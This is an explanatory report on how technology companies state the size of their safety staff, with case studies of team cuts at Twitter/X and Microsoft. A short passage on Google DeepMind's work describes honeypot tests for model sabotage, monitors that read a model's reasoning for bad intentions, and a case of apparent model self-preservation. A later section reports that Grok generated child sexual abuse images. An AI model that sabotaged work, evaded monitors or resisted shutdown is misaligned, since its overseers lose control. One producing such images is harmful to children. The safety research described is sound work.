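# Safety headcount claims and the disbanding of safety and responsible-AI teams

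## What counts as safety staff, and how companies state its size

Technology companies employ people to keep their products from doing harm. Some remove abusive posts from social networks, others test software for bias, and others study whether a very capable AI system could escape human control. A headcount claim is a company's public statement of how many people, or what share of its staff, work on safety. Companies make these claims in blog posts, transparency reports and answers to the press.

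From 2022 onward, Twitter (now X), Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all cut, split or reassigned safety or responsible-AI teams, sometimes while making claims about how many people did this work. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023), Microsoft said in a single announcement that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI and confirmed that it had dissolved its ethics and society team. Both statements can be true, since a company can end a team and still count more people than before. Whether the larger number is reassuring depends on who the people are, how much of their time they spend on this work, and what they can do when a product looks unsafe.

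### Trust and safety, responsible AI, AGI safety

The word "safety" covers three occupations that share few methods and often sit in different parts of a company.

Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules against harmful content and abuse on a service. *Key Functions and Roles*, published by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), divides the work into a dozen functions. Policy analysts draft rules, such as one on nudity in advertisements, and moderators review posts that users have reported. Data scientists estimate how much forbidden material remains on the service, and engineers train models to catch it automatically. Investigators trace networks of abusive accounts, and response analysts check whether police requests for user data are lawful. Many of the moderators may work for an outside vendor, in which case the platform's own staff manage the contract. TSPA's list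 also includes people who handle advertisers' complaints about offensive content, with a note that this is not usually a trust and safety function.

Responsible AI, often called AI ethics, is work on fairness, privacy, transparency and harm in AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. The tasks that come up most are testing whether a system treats demographic groups differently, designing models so that people can see why they gave a particular output, and documenting how a system was built and how it performs. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe volunteers who improvised, while later ones describe dedicated posts and routine procedures. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) sorts those posts into seven types of role by duties and skills.

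The work is also easy to do part time or without a dedicated title. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) is based on interviews with practitioners in product management, law, human resources, marketing and engineering, some of whom did responsible-AI work formally and others informally. A product manager who checks one model a month for bias works on responsible AI in some sense, so a company that wants to report a large headcount can include her.

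AGI safety is research and evaluation aimed at keeping very capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophic misuse. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes what one such team does at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its researchers build "honeypot" tests, realistic situations in which a model has the chance to sabotage something, and watch whether it does so. They study whether a monitor can catch bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also investigate suspicious behaviour; in one case, what looked like self-preservation turned out to come from ambiguous instructions. The team assesses the severe risks of Google's new models as well. An OpenAI advertisement for a misalignment researcher lists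 a similar mix of work: adversarial evaluations, tools that automate attacks on the company's own models, research papers, and meetings with the engineering, policy and legal teams.

The boundaries between the three categories are blurry. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness, work that could count as trust and safety or as responsible AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she joined the alignment team, which belongs to AGI safety, when she moved to Anthropic. In another advertisement, for researchers who train AI agents to act safely, OpenAI tells applicants that they need no earlier experience in safety or alignment, so a count based on career histories would probably miss some of the people OpenAI hires.

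### Central teams and embedded staff

Safety staff may work in a central team or be embedded in a product or research team. A central team is a separate unit with its own head, and it serves or reviews many product or research teams. Embedded staff report to the managers of the team they work in. TSPA's *Careers in Trust & Safety* warns job seekers that some employers list trust and safety as its own organisation, while others put the same roles under legal, product or operations. Some roles mix the two arrangements, such as product policy staff, who usually belong to the central content policy team but work on the rules for one product, such as advertising.

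Safety staff are easier to count in a central team than when they are embedded in other teams. A central team appears on an organisation chart, so an outsider can at least ask how many people it has. Counting embedded staff requires a judgement about each person. When Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for models that could pose severe risks, in 2024, much of the work happened inside a single DeepMind team. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar write, it had spread across a huge number of teams. Counting only the central team would now leave out most of the people involved, while counting everyone involved would include many who also have other jobs.

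Embedding safety staff across teams also gives companies a ready reply to low estimates. When a Bloomberg Opinion columnist published an outside count of safety staff in 2026, Anthropic answered that safety ran through all its key teams and was "not siloed into one function", according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which carried the column. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can test it without a list of the roles in question. Whether embedding makes the work better or worse is a separate dispute, with evidence on both sides.

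### What "disbanding" can mean

Disbanding a team means ending it as a unit, whether the company dismisses its members or moves them. Newspapers use "disbanded" and similar words, such as "dissolved" and "gutted", for at least five different events. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) uses the last two in one sentence, to report that Microsoft "dissolved" one team amid layoffs that "gutted" trust and safety teams elsewhere. The reader learns little from either word about where the people went.

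**Dismissal** is the simplest case. The company ends people's jobs, its payroll shrinks, and the work stops unless someone else takes it on. But a company that ends a moderation contract may remove hundreds of contractors from the work without dismissing any employees.

In a **reassignment**, employees stay at the company but their duties change, so total headcount stays the same. The safety headcount should fall, but it may not if the company still counts them for any safety work they do in their new jobs.

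In a **merger into another unit**, the team moves as a group into a larger one. Its members may do the same work at first, but the team can lose its name, leader, budget and power to hire. The loss may become clear only a year later, when vacancies go to other priorities.

A **change of reporting line** alters which managers a team answers to and can be overruled by, without changing its members. A safety group that used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the head of product is much less independent, but its headcount is the same.

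**Attrition** is the loss of staff through resignation. Management has not announced a cut and may not want one, but it decides whether to fill the empty posts. Vallone's move to Anthropic was attrition for OpenAI. Attrition can also shrink a team until closing it is a formality, or follow a closure as members who dislike their new posts leave. The column that Mint carried reports the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and the departure of its two leaders in a single sentence that doesn't show which event led to the other.

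These events often happen in combination. A company might dismiss a third of a team, merge the rest into a product group and then lose several more people to a competitor. "Disbanded" is a fair word for the result, but a critic who takes it to mean mass dismissal and a spokesman who insists that everybody was offered another job may each be right about part of what happened.

### The forms of a headcount claim

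Official statisticians have had to solve a similar problem because governments want to know how many people do research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard guide for such surveys, separates a body's own employees from external contributors and defines two measures. Headcount is the number of individuals, while full-time equivalent (FTE) weights each person by time spent on research. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a technical note on a United Nations research indicator, defines FTE as the hours a person or group actually spent on research during a reference period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Someone who spends one day of a five-day week on research counts as 0.2 FTE.

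Even with a shared manual, the figures do not always match. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, cautions that some countries leave external staff out of their headcounts, which can affect comparisons between countries. Unless a regulator demands particular numbers, a company that makes a claim about safety staff can write its own definition and choose among several forms for the claim.

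A **total** ("400 people work on safety") is the most commonly disputed form of headcount claim, and the vaguest. It may or may not include contractors, and it usually has no date more exact than the day of the announcement. It also counts a specialist the same as an engineer who fills in a form each quarter, unless the company adds a breakdown, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it said that 129 of its nearly 350 responsible-AI staff worked on it full time.

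A **share of staff** accounts for company size, but it depends on the denominator. Four hundred people are 10% of 4,000 engineers and 2% of 20,000 employees. The share also rises if the company lays off people only in other departments. Outsiders who compute a share must also account for people who work on safety part-time. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated Microsoft's share in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), it had to assume a full-time-equivalent figure and divide it by a year-old outside estimate of the company's AI workforce. The result is a rough bound, and the group acknowledged the guess.

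A **growth rate** omits the starting headcount. A team that goes from 10 people to 14 has grown by 40%. The rate can also combine new hires with existing staff who have been relabelled. Bloomberg Law reported that the people Microsoft added to its responsible-AI total in 2023 included existing employees as well as new hires. Existing staff may do the new work well, but the rate does not show whether they still have their previous work. The start date matters too, since a company that measures from the low point after layoffs will report a recovery as expansion.

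Some companies report safety spending instead of headcount. A spending figure can include contractors, whom staff counts often miss. But a figure for "safety and security" can also include software, legal fees and security guards, and a total over several years sounds larger than the yearly budget. AI developers may also promise computing power. In 2023, OpenAI offered its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Researchers need computing power to run large experiments, but a promise of it can't be converted into a number of staff.

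None of the four forms shows whether safety staff have the authority to delay or stop a launch. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that they often lack it. Practitioners say that product or model developers set their timetables and budgets, which leaves time only for surface-level tests, and that leadership resists when their work would delay a release. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies prioritize other AI development over responsible AI. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, with 27 participants on average, so it establishes that the complaint is very common but does not provide a measured rate. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, although the finding does not favor their employer.

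### A worked example

Suppose a firm says 400 people work on safety. Of these, 150 do so full time and 250 spend a fifth of their time on it. During the year the firm dismisses 30 of the full-time staff and gives safety duties to 100 people in other departments, who also spend a fifth of their time on them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 150 | 120 |
| Part-time staff (one fifth each) | 250 | 350 |
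| Headcount | 400 | 470 |
| FTE | 150 + 50 = 200 | 120 + 70 = 190 |

The headcount has risen by 17.5% and the FTE has fallen by 5%. The firm can accurately announce its largest safety workforce ever, and a newspaper can accurately report that the firm dismissed a fifth of its full-time safety staff. Each part-timer works one fifth of a week, so replacing one specialist's hours takes five part-timers, and the firm would have needed 150 new part-timers to keep its FTE unchanged.

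The result is sensitive to its least certain input, how much time part-timers actually spend on safety. If they spend a twentieth of their time on it, about one day a month, the FTE drops about 15%, from 162.5 to 137.5, while the headcount stays at 470. Few firms would have records good enough to show the true figure. The FTE also doesn't measure what the firm lost if the 30 dismissed people were the central team that reviewed each launch.

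### What to ask of a figure

Four questions follow, and they apply equally to a company's claim and to a critic's estimate.

- Whom does the figure count? This covers contractors, part-time duties, and which of the three kinds of safety work the company has in mind.
- On what date? A figure from before a layoff is no evidence about the staff after it.
- With what authority? It matters to whom these people report, and whether they can hold up a launch or only advise.
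- Who can check?

For a 2026 column in Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at four AI developers. It found 373, using a definition broad enough to include temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor key metrics. The first three measures it published cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, but not how many people work on safety.

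## Twitter, X and xAI: cuts measured by a regulator

Most headcount claims come from the company that hopes to benefit from them. Twitter is a partial exception. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, cut its staff within days and later renamed it X. Regulators in Australia and the European Union then used legal powers to make the company state how many safety staff it had. The figures cover trust and safety, and reveal little about the responsible-AI team, which was one of the first to be cut.

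### The META team

That team was called META, for Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, and was unrelated to Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Rumman Chowdhury led it as engineering director, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside* (2023), a notice of her later essay in *The Atlantic*. META studied Twitter's own software, including the algorithms that decide which posts people see, rather than judging posts as the moderators did.

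Gizmodo credits Chowdhury with launching a first-of-its-kind "algorithmic bias bounty challenge", a public contest in which META invited outsiders to look for ways an algorithm treated some groups of people worse than others. The contest adapted software companies' practice of paying outsiders who report security holes. Joan Deitchman, a senior manager on the team, wrote in a post reproduced by ForkLog that the team had pushed for more transparency about Twitter's algorithms and more choice between them, studied amplification (how much more widely an algorithm spreads some posts than others), and built tools for ethical AI. Chowdhury said that the team also had new research on political bias, which could have helped Twitter avoid punishing people unfairly for their views.

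About a week before the layoffs, Chowdhury said that her group had paused its work because of the coming takeover and had been told not to rock the boat. On 4 November 2022 she posted a screenshot that seemed to show her locked out of her work email. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen team members who said they had been laid off, and VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter’s AI and ML layoffs matter* reports that Twitter let the entire team go. According to Amnesty International USA (2022), Musk had reportedly also dismissed Twitter's global human rights team within a week of taking control.

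Twitter disbanded META by dismissing its staff. Deitchman wrote that everything the team did was gone. She was well placed to know what had happened to the people, but less able to know whether Twitter would later give some of the work to somebody else. Chowdhury told *WIRED*, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, that people mistook the work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda, versus actually being scientific work". She may be right about that attitude, but Musk cut so many people in so many departments that the end of one team is weak evidence of hostility to its subject.

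### The Australian figures

Australia's regulator for online harm, the eSafety Commissioner, required X to answer questions about how it dealt with online hate, and published the answers in January 2024. The regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the change in several categories of staff since Musk's takeover. Social Media Today puts the cut across the whole company at around 80%.

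| Category | Fall after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Whole company | around 80% |
| Trust and safety staff, worldwide | about a third |
| Safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators whom X employs directly | more than half |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | almost 80% |

An Associated Press report on the same disclosure, *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff* (McGuirk, 2024), puts the cut at 30%, so "a third" is probably rounded up.

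Safety engineers and public policy staff fared no better than the company as a whole, which cut 80% of its staff. Trust and safety staff fell by only a third, so the ratio of safety staff to all staff more than tripled, a figure a spokesman could cite to make safety look protected.

The trust and safety total fell by only a third, while directly employed moderators fell by more than half and engineers by 80%, so the total must also include a large group that shrank by less than a third. This group is most likely moderators who work for outside vendors, since X mentions "vendor partners" in its European reports. An 80% cut to a company's staff normally refers to its employees, so the trust and safety total is a poor match for that number if it contains many contractors. The gap is narrower among employees alone, where the number of moderators fell by more than half and the company's staff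 by about four fifths.

At X, the claim that safety staff were cut less than other staff holds for moderators but not for engineers, and the META team lost everybody. The importance of each cut depends on what the group did. Moderators are by far the easiest to count, but X also relies on software to find forbidden posts. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, when an automated system starts to misjudge posts, the company's engineering and data science teams diagnose the fault and adjust the system. If these are the safety engineers in the Australian figures, one in five of them remained.

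X's public statements from the same period emphasised hiring. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, X wrote in its first European transparency report, in autumn 2023, that it had analysed which languages came up most often in users' reports and had hired moderation specialists proficient in them. This may well be accurate, but within a few months the Australian regulator published X's admission, which X had not volunteered, that it had lost more than half of the moderators on its own payroll.

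### Moderators, language by language

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content. Every service under the law must publish moderation data at least once a year, and those with more than 45 million EU users, including X, must do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The most important requirement for staffing is in Article 42, which makes these very large platforms report their moderation capacity in the EU's 24 official languages. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) used the first round of reports to compare this capacity at six companies, including X. Before these reports, estimates of moderation practice had generally depended on leaked internal documents,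 according to The Media Leader.

The number of moderators in X's reports fell by more than half, with one increase along the way. It was 2,294 in the first report, according to the Daily Dot, and 1,849 in the second, according to Social Media Today. X's report on April to September (of 2024, if the six-monthly cycle held) gave 1,275. TechStory, a less dependable outlet, says the next report showed an increase of 211, which would make the total about 1,486. In October 2025 X reported another cut, and Social Media Today gives 1,059 for the report on the second half of 2025.

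| X's report | Moderators | Change since first report |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 2,294 | |
| Spring 2024 | 1,849 | −19% |
| April to September 2024 | 1,275 | −44% |
| Spring 2025 | about 1,486 (calculated) | −35% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,059 | −54% |

In September 2026, Social Media Today (2026) covered X's report on the first half of the year. The article reported another slight drop in European users but gave no new number of moderators.

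These figures are worldwide, although press coverage sometimes presents them as European. X states that its moderators "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". The figures are also headcounts that include vendors' staff, so they can't be compared directly with the Australian categories.

The drop of almost 20% in the second report prompted action from the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*, the Commission formally requested detailed information and internal documents about X's moderation resources, citing both the smaller total and the reduced coverage of EU languages. The published number did not establish whether X had enough moderators.

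Some languages have very few moderators. In the 2024 report, 1,117 of the 1,275 moderators have English as their primary language, 69 have German, 67 French, 15 Spanish and 5 Portuguese, while Italian and Bulgarian have one each. A second table lists further languages that moderators can work in, but X warns that the two tables overlap, so their figures should not be added together. Twelve of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, have no moderator in either table. In its first report, a year earlier, X listed one moderator each for Dutch, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. The Daily Dot counted 9 million users in the Netherlands, and Poland had 14 million.

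Other platforms also have gaps in language coverage, though not always on this scale. The Media Leader describes a study of DSA data in which YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had "several language blind spots". *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), an August brief from the Danish research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, examined eight large platforms and also found that they give the EU's languages unequal priority.

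#### Can the counts be trusted?

X's numbers contain small errors. In the 2024 report, the table of moderators by years in their current role adds up to 1,329, which is 54 more than the stated total. An error of 4% hardly matters for the workforce as a whole, but it does for the smaller languages, because 54 is more than twice the number of people listed under Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Bulgarian together. The first report gave English as the primary language of all 2,294 moderators, and the Daily Dot could not tell whether this was a mistake.

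Since July 2025 platforms have had to use the Commission's standard templates for their transparency reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, graded the first reports in the new format from eight platforms, including X's report on the second half of 2025. They also graded each platform's records in a public EU database, which should contain an entry for every moderation decision that restricts a user. X's report scored 4.67 out of 5, tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the highest score, but its database records scored 1, the lowest possible mark. X reported taking 388,095 actions after users' notices of illegal content, but the database held no entries from X in that category. Nearly all the entries X did send described a decision made without automation on the day the content appeared, which the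 researchers call implausible. They suspect that separate teams at X handle the reports and the database records.

The moderator count comes from the better of the two datasets, but Trujillo and colleagues found that the number of moderators proficient in English was slightly higher than X's stated total. The grades are based on formatting, completeness and consistency between figures, and the researchers did not check X's staff lists.

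The tenure table shows that 907 moderators in 2024 had spent at least a year in their current role. If the two reports were about a year apart, at most 907 of the 2,294 people in the first report were still doing the same job, and close to 1,400 had left or changed roles. The net fall was about 1,000, so X had evidently filled several hundred roles while the total shrank, some possibly with existing moderators who moved to a different kind of work. The table doesn't separate dismissals from resignations or ended contracts.

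#### Fewer moderators, or less to moderate?

A falling count would matter less if better software meant that X needed fewer people. In its report on the second half of 2025, X claimed that 99.8% of the posts its automated moderation flagged really broke the rules (precision), and that it caught 98.7% of rule-breaking posts (recall). If these figures were right, the software would miss only about one rule-breaking post in 74. But X measured them itself, and broke them down for only 7 of the 24 languages. The software also depends on the moderators. X trains its models partly on cases that moderators have reviewed, and people check a sample of each new model's decisions before launch. A language with one moderator, or none, will supply few cases for training and hardly anyone to do the checking.

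X might also need fewer moderators because it has fewer users, but X doesn't claim to have fewer users. When X had 1,849 moderators, Social Media Today put its monthly users at 550 million, or about 297,000 per moderator. X gave the same user figure in SpaceX's prospectus in May 2026, when 1,059 moderators meant about 519,000 users each, an increase of three quarters. The analytics firm SimilarWeb estimates a much smaller audience, with about 302 million mobile users in June 2026. Social Media Today says that around 85% of X's users have traditionally come by mobile, which would put the total at roughly 355 million, or 335,000 per moderator. On that estimate, the audience shrank nearly as fast as the moderation staff after spring 2024. But it is only an estimate, and Musk and X's staff keep saying that usage is at record highs, which, if true, would make the cut much harder to justify.

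Neither calculation shows whether moderation got worse, which would require evidence of what moderators achieved. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found no meaningful link in X's April 2025 report between the number of hate-speech reports X received and the number of items it removed.

### Grok and xAI

When the Commission asked X about its moderators, X also had a duty to assess the risks of the generative AI tools it offers European users. The main one is Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. X is now part of SpaceX, and X users' posts supply xAI with data for its models, according to Social Media Today.

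In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress children. According to Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that users spread on the platform. By then X had a legal duty to identify and reduce such risks, but none of its three annual reports on them mentions Grok as a risk. One report describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item".

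It is up to the Commission's investigation to decide whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out. Vergnolle argues that X should have included it. She writes that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X could not simply choose to exclude it. She says little about staffing, but the same choice of scope affects any count of safety staff.

The connection between the scandal and the missing moderators is weaker than it looks, although the dates fit, since X's count was at its lowest in the second half of 2025. Moderators deal mostly with what is already on the platform. One of X's main defences against child abuse images compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material, and a picture that Grok has just made will usually have no fingerprint on file. A model that refuses the request is a surer protection, and that depends on the people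 who train and test Grok. They are not content moderators, so a DSA table of moderators by language does not count them.

A ruling that Grok belongs in X's risk assessments could lead the Commission to ask who works on Grok's safety. The Commission has already asked X for internal documents about its moderators on similar grounds, after their number fell by less than 20%.

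## Microsoft: the ethics and society team and the responsible-AI headcount

Microsoft voluntarily published its responsible-AI staff figures. The total was nearly 350 in May 2023, two months after the company closed its ethics and society team, and passed 400 by the end of that year. The closed team had about 30 people at its largest, too few to change the total much. If its loss matters, it is because of what those people did for the designers and engineers who build Microsoft's products.

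### What the team did

The technology newsletter Platformer first reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team in a March 2023 article, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The article drew on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. The team was part of Microsoft's AI organisation and had roughly 30 employees at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

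Microsoft adopted six principles for AI in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability, but a former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read them and say they could not see how they applied. The ethics and society team's job was to show them how, and "to create rules in areas where there were none". It designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers imagine the harms an AI product might cause and discuss them during development. The game was part of a larger toolkit that the team posted publicly. Later the team turned to the risks of Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into all its products.

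Work of this kind is hard to measure because a designer who drops a bad idea after playing Judgment Call leaves no record of the harm she avoided, whereas a test for bias produces a documented result.

### From thirty people to none

In October 2022 a reorganisation left the ethics and society team with about seven people. In a meeting that Platformer heard on tape, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the organisation. One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team's concern had always been Microsoft's effect on society. Montgomery declined, saying the pressures had not changed. He said the team would survive: "It's not that it's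 going away — it's that it's evolving." The central hub would hand its abilities and responsibilities to the individual product teams.

The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, Montgomery called them to a video meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The dismissals came during a round of layoffs that eliminated 10,000 jobs across the company.

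Platformer's opening sentence, that Microsoft "laid off its entire ethics and society team", is accurate for March 2023 but could mislead readers into thinking that 30 people were dismissed. The article later explains that most members had moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Eight weeks after it appeared, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, confirmed in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that winding down the rest of the team had affected seven people. Some former members had joined user research and design teams, where Microsoft wanted more of their expertise. The total number who moved is unclear because Platformer's figure of 30 dates from 2020 and some people may have left before the reorganisation.

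Montgomery blamed the hurry to ship OpenAI's models, while Crampton wrote that experience had taught the company which structures best spread responsible AI practices. Montgomery's explanation is more credible for October, because he was speaking privately to the people he was moving and had no obvious reason to invent a motive that made the company look worse. Crampton was answering public criticism. Both explanations could be true, though, because a company in a hurry may also sincerely believe that specialists are more useful inside product teams.

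Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, according to Platformer, and had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Crampton's account also shows how closely product investment and responsible AI had become entangled. The first of the two changes she lists to Microsoft's "responsible AI ecosystem" in 2022 is new investment in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. She does not say how many people on that team work on safeguards.

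### The memo about Bing Image Creator

In 2022, the ethics and society team's last year, its researchers wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt that contained only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The researchers warned that the risks of damage to artists and bad publicity for Microsoft were serious enough to need a remedy. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

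The researchers proposed, among other things, that Microsoft stop users from entering the names of living artists and create a marketplace offering an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to further work by its responsible AI team.

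These accounts are compatible, since Microsoft may have made changes other than the two that employees named. The reply does not specify any, so an outsider cannot judge whether they were adequate. Either way, the team could only advise and had to persuade others to stop a launch, which is probably why the memo emphasized damage to the brand.

### What the Office of Responsible AI does

Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on responsible AI after the closure. The most prominent, the Office of Responsible AI, dates from 2019. Crampton runs it and reports to Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023, describes the office's work in some detail.

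The Office maintains the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for engineering teams. Microsoft published the second version in 2022. Under the Standard, a team planning an AI system starts with an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, the problem it should solve and the people it will affect. The team then has to look for possible harms, measure how often they occur and reduce them.

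Projects with higher stakes go through a second process called Sensitive Uses. Staff must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

- have a consequential effect on a user's legal status or life opportunities;
- create a risk of significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine somebody's human rights.

The Office's reviewers then examine the project together with the people building it. They refer unusual or especially consequential cases to a panel of experts from across the company, and they issue requirements that the project must meet on top of the Standard. Reviews of Custom Neural Voice, a product that imitates a particular person's voice, led Microsoft to restrict which customers could use it and to build in ways for the speaker to give consent. Microsoft has also turned down some business after a review, including a California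 police department's request for real-time facial recognition in body cameras and dashboard cameras.

The Office therefore had an influence over decisions that the ethics and society team seems to have lacked. Between July 2019 and May 2023 it handled more than 600 sensitive-use cases, almost 150 of them in the last 11 months. The monthly average rose modestly, from about 12.5 cases over the previous three years to a little under 14, although the earlier average may hide a slow start. In his foreword, Smith presents the recent number as a quickening pace.

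#### The task that former staff said nobody now had

According to Platformer, employees complained that no dedicated team now made sure Microsoft's responsible-AI principles shaped the design of its products. One called this a foundational gap in the user experience and "holistic design" of AI products. Employees did not claim that the company had abandoned responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI writes rules and judges the cases that reach it, but the ethics and society team had worked with designers before any case arose.

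The image tool shows how a harm might not trigger a Sensitive Uses review. The first trigger concerns a user's life opportunities, but an artist whose style the tool copies may not be a user. The other two triggers, injury and human rights, do not obviously cover lost commissions. Microsoft may well have reviewed the tool anyway, and it says that responsible AI staff did further work on it. On a literal reading of the triggers, though, someone had to notice the problem first, and the ethics and society team did.

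Microsoft's answer was that people inside the product teams would notice problems. It relies in particular on Responsible AI Champions, employees whom senior leaders pick from their own organisations. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the champions troubleshoot problems and advise colleagues on how to apply the Standard. This is close to the first part of the job the former employee described, showing people how the principles apply. The second part, making rules where there were none, went to the Office and its policy staff.

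Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years earlier and come away believing that it had embedded ethical principles across the organisation. But she told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that this arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

### The published totals

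When news of the closure came out, Microsoft defended itself by saying that the overall number of people working on responsible AI was rising. It told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That wording could cover almost anyone at the company. A spokesperson told Meyer that the people in product teams were "dedicated" to making sure the company kept to its principles, which suggests specialists. Microsoft gave no number in either statement.

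Crampton supplied one on 1 May 2023, and Microsoft has repeated or updated it twice.

| Source | Total | Full time | Whom Microsoft counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1 May 2023 | nearly 350 | 129, about 37% | People who work on responsible AI full time or as a core part of their jobs |
| Microsoft, 25 May 2023 | nearly 350 | more than a third | Employees in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions |
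| Microsoft, May 2024 | over 400 | more than half | Members of the "responsible AI community" in the same functions |

Microsoft's definition is better than none because it should exclude people with only occasional duties, but the company gives no minimum share of working time. Microsoft was also less careful in places. In his foreword to *Governing AI*, Smith describes almost 350 employees as "specializing" in AI governance, although the body of the paper makes clear that most had other duties too.

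In its 2024 figures, Microsoft put the growth in its responsible-AI headcount at 16.6% for the second half of 2023, which implies an increase from 350 to about 408 people. If more than half of them worked on responsible AI full time, there were at least 205 full-timers, up from 129. That is an increase of at least 76, while the total grew by about 58, so the number of part-timers must have fallen, from about 221 to 203 at most. Some part-timers presumably moved to full-time posts, which fits the mix of new hires and existing staff that Bloomberg Law reported.

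Measured in full-time equivalents, Microsoft's responsible-AI staff grew by more than the headline figure of 16.6%. If each part-timer counts as a fifth of a post, the total rose by more than 40%, from about 173 to about 246. If part-timers spent half their time on the work, the rise was about 28%. The higher headcount therefore did not come from giving more people minor duties, unless Microsoft had loosened its definition of "full time". Crampton had promised in May 2023 to hire more people and to assign more of the existing staff to responsible AI full time, and by the company's own numbers, it did so within eight months.

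Microsoft said the growth came from appointing more champions in its engineering groups and adding full-time staff for central responsible-AI infrastructure, launch-readiness assessments, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. By the end of 2023 there were more than 140 champions, over 50 of whom had joined that year. If all of them were counted as part-timers, they made up about two thirds of the part-time group, but the report does not state the overlap.

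Within a year of closing one central team, Microsoft had expanded others. This weakens Bryson's objection somewhat, because the company evidently did not try to run everything from inside the product groups. However, red teaming and launch checks need at least a prototype, while Judgment Call was for designers who were still deciding what to build.

### How a rising total fits with a lost team

The cuts are compatible with the reported growth in headcount. Seven people are 2% of 350. Adding them to the starting count, if they all belonged in it, gives a rise from 357 to 408, or 14% instead of 16.6%. Even on the extreme assumption that everyone on the 2020 team had left the company, adding 30 people to the starting count would leave a rise of about 7%.

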